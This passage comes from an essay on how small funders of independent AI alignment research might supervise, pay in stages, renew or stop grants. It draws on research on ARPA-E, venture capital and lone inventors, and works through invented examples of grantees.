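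This level of supervision is harder for a small fund to copy. ARPA-E's average award was $2.3 million, about 60 times the Long-Term Future Fund's average grant, and a director might oversee about 20 projects with the help of technical staff. If the fund's managers together worked 50 hours a week, as estimated earlier, each full-time equivalent had more than 200 new grants in the busiest year. A small fund can't hold ARPA-E's quarterly meetings, but a manager can still ask what a grantee has learned from a missed milestone. Ruth could have answered in month six by explaining what was wrong with each of her four discarded detectors.

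The evidence on early termination could soon be stronger, because ARPA-E has now supported more than 1,700 projects (Association of American Universities, 2026), almost four times the 440 that Goldstein and Kearney could examine.

### When to wait and when to intervene

The Hughes and ARPA-E results don't necessarily conflict, because the two funders support different kinds of work. Hughes chooses people and gives them years to find out which questions are worth asking, while ARPA-E chooses projects, most of which last two to three years and have technical targets. If a new battery stores half as much energy as planned, the team and the director can measure the shortfall and discuss its cause. A biologist whose first idea fails after a year may still be working in the right area but looking for the wrong thing.

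Azoulay, Fuchs, Goldstein and Kearney recommend ARPA-E's approach for research with a defined mission, on technologies that are just beginning to improve, in fields where existing institutions develop new ideas poorly. They don't propose it as a replacement for every other kind of grant.

The two funders are also more alike than their reputations suggest, because both give researchers more security than a one-year stipend does. ARPA-E lets about 94% of its projects reach the end. It also sets aside the money for a project's full planned length at the start, because Congress could cut the agency's budget to nothing in any year.

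Ruth's lie detector would suit ARPA-E's approach fairly well, since anyone can check the outcome of her test. Farid's definition of corrigibility is closer to the open-ended work that Hughes supports, but nobody has selected Farid for an outstanding record. Neither study covers a newcomer working on an open-ended theory, so that is the hardest case for a funder. Jonas's theorem falls between Ruth's and Farid's projects, because it has no measurable target but a knowledgeable reader can ask specific questions about its disputed step.

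### Paying in stages

Venture capitalists buy shares in young companies and usually provide the money in rounds. A company that runs out has to ask again, and investors can refuse. Gompers (1995), in *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital*, studied where investors used this power most in a random sample of 794 companies, and found that they monitored more frequently in industries with fewer tangible assets and more research spending. When a company owns mostly ideas rather than buildings and machines, investors can recover little if it fails, and its founder can more easily pursue personal interests at their expense.

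An alignment theorist has even fewer assets to sell than a software company, so a funder who copied these investors would pay in very short stages. But Gompers shows only where investors monitor closely, not whether this helps the companies. Investors also share in any profit, which helps pay for the time they spend monitoring, and they can look at sales or a prototype before each round. A grantmaker gets no share of profit and may have only another optimistic update from the researcher to judge by.

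Angel investors, who put their own money into very young companies, may be a closer comparison for small grants. Wong finds little evidence that they pay in stages, and they seldom take a board seat. Yet the companies they fund typically receive their first outside money within a year of starting, when uncertainty is greatest and control might seem most useful. Angel investors may forgo these controls because renegotiating every few months isn't worth the trouble when the sums are small, which would also be true of a $40,000 stipend.

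Payment in stages also exposes the recipient to trouble at the funder. In April 2026, after a 16-month internal review, the US Department of Energy sent Congress a list of 1,951 awards that it meant to keep or modify. Clean Air Task Force's *Continued uncertainty* (2026) calls the review unprompted and argues that it has created significant uncertainty for developers, and that the latest list leaves many of their questions open. The group campaigns for clean energy, so it isn't neutral, but anyone waiting 16 months to learn what would happen to an award would find it hard to plan.

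Slow payment made the problem worse. The Federation of American Scientists' *When Ambition Meets Reality* reports that only 5% of the department's money from the 2021 infrastructure law had been paid out by the end of the Biden administration, which left projects more vulnerable to cancellation. A promise to pay later is worth less to a researcher if the people who made it may lose control of the money.

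An independent researcher faces the same risk on a smaller scale. A fund that promises a year's stipend in quarterly payments could give the whole sum to a host organisation at the start. The host would release each payment automatically unless the researcher stopped work or failed to meet a condition agreed in advance. If the fund later closed or changed its priorities, the payments would continue on the same terms.

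### Investors who carry on

Paying in stages helps only if investors are willing to refuse the next round. In *Throwing good money after bad?*, Guler (2007) found that US venture capitalists became less likely to end an investment as the rounds went on, even though expected returns were falling. Guler attributes this to political and institutional pressures, which persist despite the investors' experience, competition and strong interest in profit. For example, investors may not want to admit a mistake in front of colleagues.

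Some of these later investments could be reasonable. A company that needs one small payment to reach a modest sale may be worth funding even if nobody would have invested in it at the start, and so may a researcher who needs two months to write up a disappointing result. But such cases wouldn't easily explain why investors in general became less willing to stop as prospects worsened.

In a companion study, *An Empirical Examination of Management of Real Options* (2007), Guler followed American companies founded between 1989 and 1993 until 2004. Signs of progress, such as the number of patents a company held, helped predict how investors treated companies that eventually succeeded, but not those that eventually failed. Perhaps investors stopped paying attention to evidence once a company was in trouble. The failing companies may also have had too few patents to give investors much evidence.

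Alignment funders have no patents to count, but those that keep records could run a similar check. For grants that ended badly, they could compare the renewal rates of grantees who met their milestones and those who missed them. If the rates were the same, the milestones weren't influencing renewal decisions in the cases where they mattered most.

Good investors seem to differ from mediocre ones in their ability to stop failing projects. In *A study of decision making, capabilities and performance*, Guler found no differences in how well venture capitalists managed their successes, but significant differences in how well they ended failing investments. Investors who stopped at the right time did better in the long run. More experienced firms were better at stopping, as were firms with fewer spare resources.

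The result about slack may not carry over to grantmaking. A venture capital firm that drops companies too readily eventually sees rivals profit from them. A research fund that is short of money may also stop more projects, but it will rarely learn which would have succeeded. When the Long-Term Future Fund was short of money in mid-2023, renewing a grant was more likely to mean rejecting another applicant, but the shortage didn't help the fund's managers identify whose work had stalled.

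Rita McGrath had advised companies to ruthlessly shut down uncertain projects that missed their goals, and she found Guler's results sobering. She reasoned that if professional investors struggle to do this, ordinary companies are probably far worse at it. Research charities may find it harder still, since they have no share price or profit figure to force them to decide.

### What a new reviewer sees, and misses

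If people defend their own decisions, as Staw's business students did, replacing the decision-maker should help. Barry Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput tested this in a 1997 study that followed 132 California banks over nine years. When senior managers left, banks were more likely to set aside money for bad loans and to write loans off. Changes on the board of directors had no such effect. The new managers apparently found it easier to recognise losses on loans that somebody else had approved.

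A new manager also has a selfish reason to write off loans early, because the losses look like the predecessor's fault and later results look better by comparison. The study can't separate that motive from honest judgement. A new grant manager might similarly drop an inherited project to make room for favourites, and present the decision as an impartial review.

Like turnover, distance may make investors more willing to stop backing failing projects. *Escalation of Commitment in Venture Capital Decision Making* tracks 1,060 investments in 684 European technology companies and compares domestic with foreign investors. The domestic investors showed a strong tendency to keep backing failing companies. The study considers emotional, social and institutional reasons, but foreign investors may also choose different companies. Alignment funders often know their grantees through conferences, shared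 offices and mutual friends, so most funders probably resemble the domestic investors.

ARPA-E provides a useful check on whether changing a project's director affects its outcome, because its directors leave so often that about 70% of its projects had at least one change. Goldstein and Kearney found no significant link between a change of director and either early termination or a final rating of green or red, after controlling for the type of organisation and the project's initial size and length. Projects with a new director were more likely to lead to a patent application. The National Academies concluded there was no evidence of harm from these changes.

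There is also no evidence that new directors stopped more projects, which the bank study might lead one to expect. But only 25 projects ended early, too few to reveal a moderate effect. Projects that end early also have less time to get a new director, which could hide a tendency of new directors to stop projects. The same problem affects the result about patents, because longer projects have more time for both a change of director and a patent application.

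ARPA-E also reduces the knowledge lost when a director leaves. Outside technical contractors support each director and help the next one take over, and new directors can read quarterly records. A new bank manager can similarly see in the files which borrowers have missed payments, but someone who inherits Jonas's grant would find only a research plan, a hopeful note and perhaps an introduction to a proof that takes three weeks to understand.

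An invented example shows what a funder gains and loses by having a new reviewer decide renewals. Suppose 100 researchers on slow projects ask for another year at $50,000 each, and 25 of their projects are viable. The manager who approved the original grants knows the work but wants to believe in it, and renews 90% of the viable projects and 70% of the others. A new reviewer has no earlier decision to defend but understands the work less well, and renews 60% of the viable projects and 40% of the others.

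| | Original manager | New reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Viable projects renewed | 22.5 | 15 |
| Other projects renewed | 52.5 | 30 |
| Cost of the renewals | $3.75 million | $2.25 million |
| Share of renewed projects that are viable | 30% | 33% |

The new reviewer saves $1.5 million by approving 30 fewer renewals, but drops 7.5 more viable projects. At the slow rate used earlier, those projects would have produced about 2.3 results in the next year. If each result is worth $1 million, the lost results are worth more than the savings. But if the fund spends the savings on 30 new slow projects, it can expect about 2.7 results. The new reviewer is therefore slightly better for a fund with plenty of good applicants, and worse for a fund that would leave the money unspent.

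The funder would gain much more by giving the new reviewer the original manager's knowledge. If the reviewer could renew 80% of the viable projects and still only 40% of the others, the fund would keep 20 viable projects for $2.5 million. The original manager could write down at the start why they believed in the project and which step worried them most, then answer the reviewer's questions at renewal without voting. If the manager has left by then, as several did at the Long-Term Future Fund, that note may be the only record of what they knew.

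### Working alone

A common argument is that researchers who work alone produce both more failures and more breakthroughs because they are free from other people's caution. If so, they would suit a funder who practices hits-based giving.

In 2010, Jasjit Singh and Lee Fleming compared lone inventors with teams across more than half a million patented inventions, judging each invention by how often later patents cited it. People who invented alone were more likely than teams to produce very poor inventions and less likely to produce breakthroughs. Both differences were larger for people without an organisation behind them. On this evidence, a funder who supports people working alone should expect more failures, with no increase in breakthroughs to compensate.

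Singh and Fleming suggest two reasons for teams' advantage. Colleagues point out bad ideas before anyone spends much time on them, which reduces the number of very poor results. They also bring knowledge from different areas, which allows more unusual combinations and so more breakthroughs. The range of members' technical experience and the number of past collaborators outside the team explained part of the advantage.

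The comparison may still exaggerate the harm of working alone. Lone inventors may have had less money or skill, or an idea that had already failed to attract a partner. An inventor with many former colleagues may also collect more citations because more people know about the work. The data include only patents, so they leave out lone inventors and teams who worked for years and never finished anything.

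Patents are a poor guide to how many alignment theorists will succeed, but the reasons proposed for the patent findings apply quite well to theorists. For example, a colleague from another part of mathematics might have recognised Jonas's disputed step from an old counterexample. John Wentworth's impression that working with David Lorell roughly tripled his productivity also fits, although both his impression and the patent findings could partly reflect which people find good partners.

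The data don't justify refusing a renewal just because someone works alone. They are more useful for deciding what a funder should add to the grant, such as a paid critic. Two hours a month with one, at $100 an hour, would cost $2,400 a year, or 4% of a $60,000 stipend. The critic could come from a neighbouring field and have no part in the renewal decision, so that Jonas can safely tell them the proof is going badly.
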